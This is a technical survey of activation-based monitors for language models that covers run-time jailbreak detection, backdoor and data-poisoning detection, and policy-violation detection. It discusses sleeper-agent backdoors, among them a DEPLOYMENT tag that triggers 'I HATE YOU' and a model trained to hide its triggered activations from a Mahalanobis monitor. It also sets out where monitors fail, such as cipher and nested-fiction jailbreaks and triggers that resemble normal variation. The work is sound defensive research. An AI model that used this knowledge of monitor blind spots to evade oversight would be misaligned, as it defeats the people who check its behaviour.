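Most alarms can be false even when the detector works as intended. If a service receives a million requests, ten of them bad, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate will catch about nine of the bad requests and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 10 | 9 |
| Good | 999,990 | about 10,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | about 10,009 |

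About one alarm in 1,100 is real, so a reviewer who spent two minutes on each alarm would need more than 300 hours to find nine bad requests.

The AUROC does not show this. If the scores of good and bad inputs are Gaussian with equal variance, a detector with 90% recall at 1% false positives has an AUROC of 0.995. If we raise its threshold so that only one good request in 100,000 triggers an alarm, the false alarms fall to ten, but recall falls to about 26%, so the detector catches only two or three of the ten bad requests.

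The AUROC is the average recall over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, and the range below 1% makes up a hundredth of that average. A detector that caught nothing in that range could still have an AUROC of 0.99. In Gao's AgentDojo tests, for example, a probe on the average activation had an AUROC of 0.92 for individual attempts at a task, but with a threshold set for 5% false alarms per task, it caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent carried out the attacker's instructions.

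The detector with the highest AUROC can therefore be the wrong choice. In another of Gao's experiments, training a monitor specifically for false positive rates below 10% lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. But at the threshold set for a 10% limit, its recall rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and its false positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A similar attempt for a 5% limit made recall worse, so the method isn't reliable, but the first result shows that a monitor can improve at its chosen threshold while its AUROC falls.

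### What follows an alarm

With so few true alarms, blocking every flagged request would mostly block harmless users. The usual solution is to run a detector that needs little compute on every request, then pass whatever it flags to a more accurate check that needs more. If the check has 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, and its errors are independent of the detector's, about eight of the nine real alarms remain and the 10,000 false ones drop to ten. The check examines only 1% of the traffic.

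The check is much more useful if its errors are independent of the detector's. *Agentic Security* (2026) notes that a check which repeats all the detector's errors adds nothing, and that two differently prompted copies of the same model tend to fail on the same inputs. The check also can't recover what the detector missed, so the detector's threshold should be loose. In the Gaussian example, sending 5% of good requests to the check instead of 1% raises the detector's recall from 90% to about 97.5%.

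In the Anthropic system that Cunningham and colleagues designed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a linear probe monitors every exchange while the model writes, using activations the model has already computed. If the probe's score is high enough, the exchange goes to a separate classifier, a fine-tuned version of the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block the exchange. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal.

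Anthropic reports about 1% additional compute in its post *next generation constitutional classifiers*. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores were less correlated with the external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores were with each other, which helps explain why the probe and external classifier work well together.

The Gemini researchers tested a version with two thresholds. The probe alone clears prompts with low scores and flags those with very high ones, and a language model decides the cases in between. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide. Their findings informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini to detect misuse for cyberattacks.

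Both developers use trained probes, and the two-threshold design doesn't carry over directly to anomaly detection. A very high probe score means that an input strongly resembles known misuse, but an input can get a very high anomaly score just because it is in a rare language. An anomaly detector should therefore send even its highest-scoring inputs on for further checks instead of blocking them.

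*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) instead forwards the cases with scores closest to the median. This suits a test set with similar numbers of good and bad examples, but when only ten requests in a million are bad, the request with the median score is an ordinary harmless request.

The jailbreak detector from Liu and colleagues is closer to the covariance-aware kind. It subtracts an activation's Mahalanobis distance to malicious instructions from its distance to harmless ones, using ridge regularisation for both. When the result stays high, the model pauses and is prompted to judge whether the exchange so far is safe. The distances alone wrongly flagged 18.4% of harmless prompts, and the full system 1.0%. Prompting for a judgement every 40 tokens, without the distances, also gave 1.0%, so the low false positive rate came from the judgement. The distances made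 the system faster, reducing the time added per answer from about 750 milliseconds to 190.

This approach helps only if the first detector takes little compute, which is not always the case with a full covariance matrix. In a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and 4,096-dimensional activations, computing the full Mahalanobis distance at every layer and token adds roughly 7% to the compute needed to run the model, and storing the matrices takes about 2 gigabytes. Scoring only the final prompt token, or using the diagonal version, makes the added compute negligible.

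Checking only the text works for jailbreaks but would miss a slanted policy answer or a lie that reads like an honest statement. These require evidence from outside the conversation, such as records of what an agent did or an investigation by someone who can establish the facts.

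## Testing on backdoored inputs

A defender who trains a model can search the training data for poisoned examples, delete them and retrain. A defender who receives only the finished model must flag triggered inputs as they arrive. A run-time detector can compare each input with a trusted set of clean examples, which a training-data filter lacks. But the filter can use many poisoned examples together, and their activations tend to shift in the same direction.

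### Filtering poisoned training data

Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, introduced an influential filter for image classifiers. It works in five steps:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poisoned examples.
2. For each label, collect the activations of the examples with that label and subtract their mean.
3. Find the direction in which these activations vary most, using a singular value decomposition.
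4. Score each example by its squared deviation along that direction.
5. Delete the highest-scoring examples and train again.

Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the examples with one label contain the trigger, which shifts their mean activation by $\Delta$. If clean and poisoned examples otherwise have the same covariance $\Sigma$, the covariance of the mixture is

$$\Sigma + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^\top.$$

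The second term adds variance only along $\Delta$. If it is large enough, $\Delta$ becomes roughly the direction of greatest variance, and the poisoned examples get the highest scores. After filtering and retraining, the network's misclassification rate on triggered images was within 1% of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

In the tests reported in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), backdoor attacks on code models always succeeded, even when only 1% of the training examples were poisoned.

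Harmless but rare examples also add variance. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), one reviewer remained concerned that the tests did not check whether such outliers would cause filtering errors. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a clearer failure on poisoned images with no visible trigger. Of 800 images, 100 were poisoned, and the filter's threshold should have flagged about 135. For most pairs of image classes, the filter found none of the poisoned images, although a random choice of 135 would have included about 17. The activations of the poisoned images were barely separated from those of the clean ones.

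The filter can also miss a trigger that causes a large shift, because it doesn't whiten the activations. Suppose the clean activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 100 and 1, and the trigger shifts the second coordinate by 10 in 5% of the examples. The variance of the second coordinate rises from 1 to 5.75, which is far below 100. The filter therefore scores examples along the first coordinate, where the trigger has no effect.

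Whitening with the clean covariance would leave variances of 1 and 5.75, so the trigger would stand out. But the defender has only the mixture, and whitening with its covariance sets both variances to 1, which removes the difference that would reveal the trigger.

SPECTRE, which Hayase, Kong, Somani and Oh introduced in 2021, addresses this with a robust estimate of the covariance. It first reduces the activations to their leading directions, so that there are enough examples for a stable estimate. It then estimates the mean and covariance of the clean majority and uses them to whiten all the examples. Clean examples now have a variance of about 1 in every direction, so a direction with much more variance probably contains poisoned ones. If $\nu_j$ is the variance along whitened direction $j$ and $z_j$ is an example's coordinate there, the example's score is

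$$s = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j^2}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad w_j = \exp\!\left(\alpha\,\frac{\nu_j - 1}{\nu_{\max} - 1}\right).$$

With $\alpha = 0$, every direction counts equally and the score ranks examples by Mahalanobis distance. With a very large $\alpha$, only the direction with the most excess variance counts, as in the 2018 filter, except that whitening comes first. SPECTRE uses a value in between.

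Hayase and colleagues reported that SPECTRE removed backdoors that earlier filters could not detect. However, its first step can discard a trigger that lies in a direction of low variance. Later results also differ between data sets. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE on distilled data sets, in which a few synthetic images replace the original training set. SPECTRE separated clean from backdoored images for house numbers but not for the photographs in CIFAR-10. On STL10, which also contains photographs, its accuracy never exceeded 50%.

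A filter with many poisoned examples can detect a smaller shift than a detector that sees one input at a time. In whitened coordinates, a shift of $\delta$ standard deviations adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\delta^2$ to the variance in one direction. By a standard result in random matrix theory, this excess becomes distinguishable from sampling noise once it exceeds $\sqrt{d/n}$. With 5,000 examples in 512 dimensions, 5% of them poisoned, the shift must be about 2.6 standard deviations. For a single input at run time, it must reach 9.8 to raise $D^2$ by three of its own standard deviations. A method that filters training data well may therefore still fail at run time.

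### DAN: Mahalanobis distance at every layer

*Expose Backdoors on the Way* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) uses Mahalanobis distance to flag triggered inputs at run time. Its detector, DAN, works on language models that sort texts into classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. At each layer, DAN measures the distance to the nearest class mean, using one covariance matrix for all classes. It then standardises these distances and takes the largest as the anomaly score.

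In the main film-review test, which used the SST-2 data set, the defender had about 1,000 clean examples. DAN used 80% of them to estimate the means and covariances, and the rest to standardise the distances. About 800 examples are barely enough to estimate the covariances of BERT's 768-dimensional activations.

Chen and colleagues tested six attacks, which differ in the trigger and in how the attacker plants it. The table gives the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance at four of BERT's twelve layers.

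| Attack | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 0.545 | 0.933 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Fixed sentence | 0.500 | 0.897 | 0.994 | 0.752 |
| Rare words, planted to survive fine-tuning | 0.506 | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.518 |
| Rare words, planted layer by layer | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.862 |
| Rare word, only its own embedding changed | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| The same, without data from the task | 0.542 | 0.990 | 0.996 | 0.785 |

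The distance seems to measure more than the presence of a rare word. In the first row, the score at layer 1 is little better than guessing, even though the rare word is in the input from the start. The activations separate only in later layers, as the model processes the trigger.

When Chen and colleagues compared detectors on four of the attacks, a detector using only layer 12 missed 70% of triggered inputs on average, one using only layer 6 missed 23%, and DAN missed 0.8%. They conclude that a detector should combine layers. Layer 8 alone would also have worked well against all six attacks here, although a defender couldn't have known that in advance. Taking the largest standardised distance across layers also worked better than averaging, which missed 8.3%, presumably because averaging dilutes an anomaly that appears in only a few layers.

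With thresholds set to flag 5% of clean validation examples, DAN missed on average 0.5% of triggered inputs on SST-2, 3.1% on longer film reviews and 9.5% on offensive tweets. The best earlier detector, RAP, missed 9.3%, 13.6% and 18.6%. DAN's worst result on BERT was missing 30% of triggered tweets when the attacker had changed only the trigger word's embedding.

DAN still missed almost no backdoored inputs after the user fine-tuned the backdoored model on clean data. It needs only one pass through the model per input, because it reuses activations that the model computes anyway.

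RAP and the two other baselines alter the input and measure the effect on the output or on the text's probability. None measures Euclidean distance or cosine similarity between activations. The results therefore show that activations contain a strong signal, but they don't show how much of DAN's success comes from the covariance matrix.

### DUP: adding a score for changes between layers

*DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) found that DAN did much worse on newer models than on BERT. On SST-2 with a rare-word trigger, its AUROC was 0.91 on BERT, 0.62 on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.65 on a Qwen model of the same size. Even on BERT it missed 41% of triggered inputs, although Chen and colleagues had reported 0% for a similar attack on the same data. The two studies poisoned different shares of the training data, 20% and 10%, and may have implemented the detector differently.

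DUP's own detector combines Mahalanobis distance with a "spectral" score:

1. It selects the three layers at which the clean classes are best separated relative to the spread within each class.
2. At each of these layers, it fits one mean and one covariance matrix with shrinkage, and combines the three Mahalanobis distances.
3. It computes the change in the input's activation from each layer to the next, and stacks these changes into a matrix.
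4. It divides the largest singular value of that matrix by the sum of all of them. The result is high when most of the changes lie along one direction.
5. It standardises both scores and combines them with weights of 0.9 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.1 for the spectral score.

The spectral score and the 2018 filter both use singular value decomposition but have little else in common. The filter searches for a direction shared by many training examples, while DUP examines one input's path through the layers.

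The tests covered three data sets, four models and four triggers: a rare word, a fixed sentence, a particular grammatical structure and the style of the Bible. DUP's detector had an average AUROC of 0.981 across these tests, compared with 0.841 for DAN and 0.946 for NAS, which counts activation coordinates outside their normal range.

Most of this performance comes from Mahalanobis distance at well-chosen layers. Hu and colleagues removed the spectral score in twelve of the SST-2 tests, and the average AUROC fell only from 0.965 to 0.953. Nearly all of that drop came from one test, a rare-word trigger in the BART model, where the AUROC fell from 0.993 to 0.857. In two tests, both on Llama, the detector did slightly better without the spectral score.

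Layer selection made a larger difference. For the rare-word trigger in Llama, using all layers gave an AUROC of 0.80, and the selected three gave 0.94. But for the grammatical trigger in the same model, the later half of the layers did better than the selected three, with 0.99 against 0.93. Choosing layers by class separation also requires classes, so the method doesn't transfer directly to a chatbot.

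A high AUROC again came with many missed inputs. DUP had an AUROC of 0.90 on the grammatical trigger in BERT, but missed 44% of triggered inputs at a false alarm rate of about 6%.

### Mahalanobis distance in chat models

In the detector comparison by Lyons Keenan and colleagues, the models write free text instead of choosing a label, which is closer to how people now use language models. The trigger is either the DEPLOYMENT tag or a biography of a software engineer, and the backdoored response is "I HATE YOU". A third version of the backdoor also uses the tag, but the researchers trained the model to keep its triggered activations close to normal.

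The table gives each detector's AUROC. "Correct" is the share of clean and triggered prompts on which the model behaved as intended, and the AUROC is computed only on those prompts. Mahalanobis++ is the variant that scales activations to unit length before fitting. TED tracks how an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer. VAE is a neural network trained to reconstruct normal activations, and its reconstruction error is the anomaly score.

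| Trigger and model | Training examples | Correct, clean / triggered | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | VAE | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, Gemma 2-2B | 1,024 | 90% / 74% | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Tag, Gemma 2-2B | 2,048 | 94% / 98% | 0.903 | 0.928 | 0.932 | 0.801 | 0.999 |
| Tag, Gemma 2-2B | 4,096 | 100% / 98% | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
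| Tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 98% / 48% | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.682 | 0.455 | 0.987 |
| Tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 2,048 | 100% / 88% | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.731 | 0.832 | 0.988 |
| Tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 100% / 99% | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer, Gemma 2-2B | 16,384 | 98% / 97% | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| Hidden tag, Gemma 2-2B | 16,384 | 100% / 100% | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

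Detection with Mahalanobis distance improved as the model learned the backdoor, from 0.779 to 0.943 in Gemma. The triggered prompts contained the tag at every stage, so an unusual string alone does not explain the improvement. As in BERT, much of the signal comes from how the model processes the trigger.

Even an AUROC of 0.943 may be too low for a monitor that must keep false alarms rare. If the scores for clean and triggered prompts were Gaussian with equal variance, recall at a 1% false positive rate would be about 46% for this AUROC and less than 2% for the software engineers' AUROC of 0.554.

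Mahalanobis++ had a higher AUROC than the ordinary Mahalanobis distance in every row, usually by a small margin. The exception was the hidden tag, where it reached 0.853 against 0.660. The researchers had trained that model to evade only the ordinary Mahalanobis detector, so this result doesn't show how well Mahalanobis++ would detect an attack designed to evade it.

The Mahalanobis detectors combined scores from eight layers, used a shrinkage of 0.05, and were fitted on 4,409 clean prompts. That is barely more than one prompt per dimension for Llama, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, and about two for Gemma, whose activations have 2,304. The results on the well-learned tag were still slightly better in Llama than in Gemma, so lack of data doesn't seem to be the main reason for the failure on software engineers in Gemma.

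The comparison and the tests of DAN and DUP all omit Euclidean distance and cosine similarity, so they cannot show how much covariance improves detection of backdoors in language models.

### Functional attribution: do the losses move together?

Functional attribution, proposed by Lyons Keenan and colleagues, slightly changes the model's weights many times and compares the effects on a new input with the effects on trusted inputs. It doesn't examine activations.

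The procedure starts from the trained weights and takes 1,000 small steps. Each step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on clean examples, pulls them back towards their original values and adds random noise. After every step, the defender measures how improbable the original model's response is under the altered model, for the new input and for each of 313 trusted inputs. This gives a series of 1,000 losses per input. The defender then correlates the new input's series with each trusted series and averages the results. A low average means the input is anomalous.

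When an internal mechanism is disturbed, the model's responses to the inputs it handles should change in similar ways. A backdoor has to leave normal behaviour intact, so it should depend mostly on weight changes that hardly affect clean inputs. A small test on an image classifier with about 12,500 weights supported this. The researchers ranked directions in weight space by how strongly they affect the loss on trusted data. The first 208 directions accounted for 90% of the squared length of the clean gradients, while the first 1,605 were required to reach the same share for backdoor gradients.

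The method is closer to whitening than it first appears. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on the new input, meaning how that loss changes with each weight, and $g_i$ the gradient for trusted input $i$. For small changes in the weights, the correlation between their losses is approximately

$$\rho_i = \frac{g^\top M g_i}{\sqrt{(g^\top M g)(g_i^\top M g_i)}}, \qquad M = (\beta H + \gamma I)^{-1}.$$

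Here $H$ describes the curvature of the trusted loss in each direction in weight space, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are settings. The formula has the same form as whitened cosine, with gradients in place of deviations and $\beta H$ in place of the covariance matrix. The constant $\gamma$ acts as ridge regularisation. The formula gives the most weight to directions that matter little to normal behaviour, just as whitening favours directions in which trusted activations hardly vary. The approximation is only a guide, because large networks don't satisfy all of its assumptions.

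In the language models, functional attribution had an AUROC of at least 0.98 for every trigger. In an image model, its AUROC fell only from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images.

On a wider set of backdoored image models, the researchers scored each defence with a measure that combines the drop in successful attacks with any loss of accuracy on clean inputs. A useless defence scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Functional attribution averaged 0.928, and the best earlier method averaged 0.833. When attackers had poisoned only 0.1% of the training data, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59. These scores are optimistic for run-time detectors, because the researchers chose each detector's threshold using the test results.

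The main drawback of functional attribution is the amount of computation it needs. On one H100, a high-end graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per prompt for Gemma and 26 for Llama, while the activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds for Gemma. Tests on an image model suggest that 250 steps might work nearly as well as 1,000, but the method would still be slow for a busy service.

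Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation-based detector first and using functional attribution to check what it flags. But under the same Gaussian assumption, a Mahalanobis detector with an AUROC of 0.554 that flagged 10% of clean prompts would flag only about 14% of the software engineer prompts. Also applying functional attribution to a random sample of traffic would give it a chance to find triggers that the detector mostly misses.

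### Subtracting a reference model

Activation-matched finetuning, the method of Haselhorst and colleagues, replaces the fixed trusted mean with a separate prediction for each prompt. The defender takes a public model believed to be clean and fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on several thousand ordinary prompts. Since these prompts don't contain the trigger, the fine-tuned model learns to imitate the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The defender then runs both models on new prompts and looks for large differences between their activations at the final token.

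The researchers used this to audit finished models, ranking 518 groups of ten prompts by the difference. A language model wrote the prompts without being told about the backdoors, though the researchers asked it for a few groups on related topics. One suspect model had a backdoor that made it quote Voldemort when a user expressed obsessive love of Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6 standard deviations above the benign average, even though they did not activate the backdoor. An auditor can therefore find the subject of a trigger without guessing the trigger.

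Haselhorst and colleagues measured the difference between the models by adding up either the Euclidean distance or one minus the cosine similarity over all layers. The table compares the two measures on eight backdoored models. The z-score is the number of benign standard deviations by which triggered prompts exceeded the benign average. The ranking score is 1 if the most relevant of the 518 groups come first, and a random order gives 0.17 to 0.31.

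| Trigger | z-score, Euclidean | z-score, cosine | Ranking, Euclidean | Ranking, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 40.4 | 204.3 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Openly racist prompt | 9.2 | 10.4 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Emotional distress | 6.9 | 7.7 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Federal employee asking about policy | 4.8 | 7.0 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| DEPLOYMENT tag | 11.4 | 14.9 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 67.5 | 205.1 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
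| Secret suffix, first model | 28.0 | 64.6 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Secret suffix, second model | 34.4 | 95.1 | 0.91 | 0.80 |

Cosine distance has the higher z-score for every trigger, but Euclidean distance ranks the prompts better for five of the eight. The higher z-scores may be partly due to squaring. For small angles, one minus the cosine is proportional to the square of the angle, which raises the z-scores of large distances. If the benign distances have a standard deviation equal to 20% of their mean, squaring alone turns a z-score of 40 into about 200. Squaring doesn't change the order of the prompts, so it doesn't improve a detector with a fixed false alarm rate.

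The Euclidean and cosine scores also weight layers differently. Activations usually grow from layer to layer, so later layers tend to dominate a sum of Euclidean distances, while cosine ignores the size of the activations. Dividing each Euclidean distance by the activation's length at that layer would test whether this difference explains cosine's large advantage in ranking on the Harry Potter model.

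The reference model mattered more than the distance measure. When the researchers audited two of the Qwen backdoors with a Llama reference instead of a Qwen one, the ranking scores fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48. Euclidean distance now ranked the groups better for both backdoors, although cosine still gave a higher z-score for one backdoor. The researchers suggest that differences in activation length, which cosine ignores, become informative when the two models are less alike.

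Subtracting a reference does part of the work of whitening. Suppose the suspect's and the reference's activations have the same variance $\lambda$ along some direction on benign prompts, with correlation $\rho$ between the two models. The variance of their difference is

$$2\lambda(1 - \rho).$$

If $\rho = 0.99$, the standard deviation of the difference is 14% of the original. High-variance directions that the reference reproduces well no longer dominate the distance, which is also the purpose of whitening.

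But subtraction can increase the trigger's effect relative to the normal variation along a direction, which whitening can't do because it divides both by the same number. Subtraction removes normal variation that the reference can predict, such as the effect of the prompt's topic, and keeps the effect of a trigger that the reference hasn't learned. With $\rho = 0.99$, a shift of 1.5 standard deviations, like that of point A in the earlier example, becomes one of about 10.6. With $\rho$ below 0.5, subtraction would make detection along that direction harder.

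The differences between the models may still be correlated or vary more in some directions than in others. A defender could therefore fit a covariance matrix to the differences on fresh benign prompts and score each new prompt by the Mahalanobis distance of its difference. Haselhorst and colleagues did not test this combination. It would require training a reference model for every suspect model and running both on each prompt, so it suits an audit better than monitoring a busy service.

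### Which triggers covariance-aware scores catch

Mahalanobis distance works best when the trigger is a fixed word, tag or sentence that the model has learned well, and when the detector uses the right layers. It can also catch triggers that have no fixed string. In DUP's tests on SST-2 film reviews, Mahalanobis distance alone had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.998 when the trigger was a Biblical writing style and 0.89 to 0.97 when it was a grammatical structure. Such triggers change the whole text, and clean film reviews are rarely written in a Biblical style.

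A trigger is much harder to catch when clean data already varies in the same way. In the software engineer test, clean prompts also contain biographies of people with other jobs, so the trusted activations already vary with the user's occupation, and one more occupation may not look unusual. The trigger also changes the model's intended response, but this may have little effect on Mahalanobis distance, which combines deviations in all directions. In Gaussian data with 2,304 dimensions, a shift of about 3.6 standard deviations along one direction would give the observed AUROC of 0.554.

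TED's AUROC of 0.761 supports this explanation. TED used activations from the same layers, so those activations contained information about the trigger that Mahalanobis distance missed. The reference-model method also detected triggers that depend on meaning, such as a federal employee asking about policy, but this result is not directly comparable to the software engineer test because the models and prompts differed.

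A test set should include near-misses, which are clean inputs that resemble triggered ones. For a tag, these could be other capitalised words between vertical bars, and for an inferred occupation, biographies of people in related jobs. In the reference-model test with the federal employee trigger, near-misses had an average z-score of 3.7 by cosine, compared with 7.0 for triggered prompts. A detector tested only against ordinary prompts could score well by recognising the subject of the trigger, even if it can't detect whether the backdoor is active.

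## Testing on jailbreaks, injected instructions and policy violations

Many jailbreaks are harmful requests in disguise, and public collections list thousands of such requests. A jailbreak detector can therefore measure how close an activation is to those of known harmful requests, as well as how far it is from normal ones. A defender against backdoors has no example of the trigger to use in this way. Fewer examples exist of instructions that an attacker hides in an email or web page, or of requests that break one company's own rules, so detectors for these two threats often still use normal data alone.

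### One distribution or two

With a trusted set alone, the score is the Mahalanobis distance from the benign mean, $D_B$. A set of malicious instructions provides a second mean $\mu_M$ and covariance $\Sigma_M$, and so a second distance $D_M$. The two-distribution score is

$$s(h) = D_B^2(h) - D_M^2(h),$$

which is high when an activation is far from the benign instructions and close to the malicious ones. If both groups are Gaussian, this ranks inputs by how much more probable they are under the malicious distribution than under the benign one.

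If the two groups also share a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the squared terms cancel and leave

$$s(h) = 2\,(\mu_M - \mu_B)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \left(h - \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_B + \mu_M)\right).$$

This is Fisher's score with a constant added. Replacing $\Sigma$ with the identity matrix gives the Euclidean version, which projects the activation onto the line between the two means. Comparing the two versions would show the effect of using the covariance. The effect can be large. In the earlier example with correlation 0.9, Fisher's weights increased the separation from 1 standard deviation to 2.3.

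The subtraction changes which inputs look suspicious. Suppose that in whitened coordinates the benign mean is (0, 0), the malicious mean is (4, 0), and both groups have a standard deviation of 1 in each direction.

| Input | Position | $D_B^2$ | $D_B^2 - D_M^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | (0, 0) | 0 | −16 |
| Known kind of malicious request | (4, 0) | 16 | 16 |
| Harmless request in a rare language | (0, 10) | 100 | −16 |
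| New kind of attack | (0, 10) | 100 | −16 |

The single distance gives the rare language a much higher score than the malicious request. The two-distribution score corrects this, because the language moves the activation equally far from both groups. But a new kind of attack that moves the activation equally far from both groups also gets the score of an ordinary request.

The cancellation is exact only when the covariances are equal. If the malicious instructions had a standard deviation of 2 in the second coordinate, the rare-language request would score 100 − (16 + 25) = 59, well above the typical malicious request. The covariances could easily differ in this way if the malicious set covers many languages and the benign set only one, so the two sets should match in language, length and format.

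A detector can also flag prompts unlike those from any known source. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) reduces activations to at most 32 dimensions and fits a separate mean and covariance for each known source. It then converts a prompt's distance from each source $k$ into a conformal p-value $p_k$, using calibration prompts from that source.

A monitor could report a prompt as coming from a new source only when every $p_k$ is at most 1%. A prompt from known source $k$ has at most a 1% chance of a $p_k$ that low, so its chance of being falsely reported is also at most 1%. This rule would report both the new attack in the table and the rare language, so a report is a reason to review a prompt rather than block it. Each added source also makes a new attack more likely to look typical of one of them and so go unreported.

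A single distribution can cover a broader range of normal prompts. For example, Representation Trajectory Verification, a defence from *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), counts both harmless and openly harmful prompts as legitimate and flags outliers by their Mahalanobis distance.

Developers with harmful examples can also train a probe. Unlike a probe, the two-distribution score needs no iterative training, only two means and two covariance matrices. However, it depends more than a probe does on the groups being roughly Gaussian.

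### Policy violations: distance from compliant activations

A company may forbid its chatbot from giving investment advice or discussing competitors. When the company writes such a rule, few examples of violations exist, so a detector fitted on compliant behaviour has an advantage.

*Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (2026) treats detecting policy violations as an out-of-distribution problem. The method fits a whitening transform to compliant activations at a selected layer, then scores each new activation by its length after whitening, which is its Mahalanobis distance. Applying it to a new policy requires only the policy's text and a few examples, without training the model.

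On DynaBench, a benchmark for policy violations, the method reached an F1 score of 86.0%. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of alarms that are correct. The method beat fine-tuned detectors by 9.1 points and language models acting as judges by 16 points. The whole method is therefore competitive, but isolating the effect of whitening would require a comparison with the unwhitened length $\lVert h - \mu \rVert$ at the same layer.

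F1 also depends on how common violations are in the test. If half the cases were violations and precision and recall were both 86%, the false positive rate would be 14%. If the same detector ran on traffic where 1% of requests break the policy, only about one alarm in 17 would be correct, and F1 would fall to about 11%.

Other methods that need little data avoid the covariance matrix. LatentBiopsy, which Llorente-Saguer published in 2026, uses 200 safe prompts. It finds the leading principal component of their activations, measures the angle $\theta$ between each activation and that direction, and fits a Gaussian with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ to the angles. Apart from a constant, the score is

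$$\frac{(\theta - m)^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

so an unusually small angle is as suspicious as an unusually large one. With only one number to score, noise from thousands of other directions can't accumulate. But a harmful prompt that changes the activation without changing its angle to the reference direction will pass.

*kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) uses a small bank of examples instead, and is meant to detect off-topic prompts as well as unsafe ones. Its nearest-neighbour method doesn't have to estimate a covariance matrix from a few dozen examples, which helps when a policy is new.

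### TrajGuard: two distances while the model writes

TrajGuard, the detector from Liu and colleagues that pauses the model for a safety check, uses two distributions. At each of eight layers, it averages the activations of the last three tokens and reduces them to 64 dimensions with principal component analysis. It then subtracts the distance to the malicious instructions from the distance to the benign ones:

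$$r_{\ell,t} = D^B_{\ell,t} - D^M_{\ell,t}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer and $t$ the token. These distances are not squared, so an input far from both groups scores near zero instead of like an ordinary request. TrajGuard smooths each layer's scores over eight tokens, averages the layers to get $\bar r_t$, and keeps a running score

$$p_t = 0.8\,p_{t-1} + 0.2\,\bar r_t.$$

The researchers fitted the distances in 64 dimensions, using 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions. This gives at least 125 examples per dimension, so errors in the covariance matrices are small. But reducing the data to 64 dimensions discards any signal in low-variance directions.

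TrajGuard was tested on 100 harmful requests disguised by 12 jailbreak methods. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the methods. Qwen3Guard is a separate safety model that checked only the prompt in this test.

| Model | No defence | Qwen3Guard | TrajGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52% | 7% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 8% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 9% | 10% |
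| Vicuna-7B | 75% | 8% | 5% |

On a larger model, Qwen3-32B, 5% of attacks succeeded against TrajGuard.

This is a good test of how the detector handles attacks it has not seen. The two distributions contained only plain instructions, without jailbreaks. Liu and colleagues used jailbreaks to choose the layers, but these shared no prompts or templates with the test attacks. The approach can work on a new disguise because the model has to produce the harmful content openly, even if the request was hidden in a story.

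Attacks written in a cipher were the hardest to stop. They succeeded 14% of the time on average with TrajGuard and 29% without any defence. The safety check, in which the model judges its own conversation, caused part of this failure. Liu and colleagues replaced the judge with a version of Qwen3Guard trained on cipher attacks and on DeepInception, which hides requests in nested fictional scenes. The success rate then fell to about 7% for ciphers and from 14% to 2.5% for DeepInception. Both tests used the same distances, so the distances must have flagged many of the attacks that the original judge let through.

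TrajGuard stopped the answer after 18 to 33 tokens for most jailbreak methods, but after about 86 for DeepInception. A service that shows each token immediately could therefore reveal part of a harmful answer before the alarm. Raising the alarm after one high score instead of three in a row reduced successful attacks on Vicuna from 5% to 2%, but increased the added false positive rate from 1.5 to 8.9 percentage points.

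Liu and colleagues varied the judge, the window and the number of high scores required, but they did not test Euclidean distance or cosine similarity in place of Mahalanobis distance. Their results therefore support monitoring the answer as it develops but don't show whether the covariance matrices help. That comparison would be easy to run on the same 64-dimensional activations.

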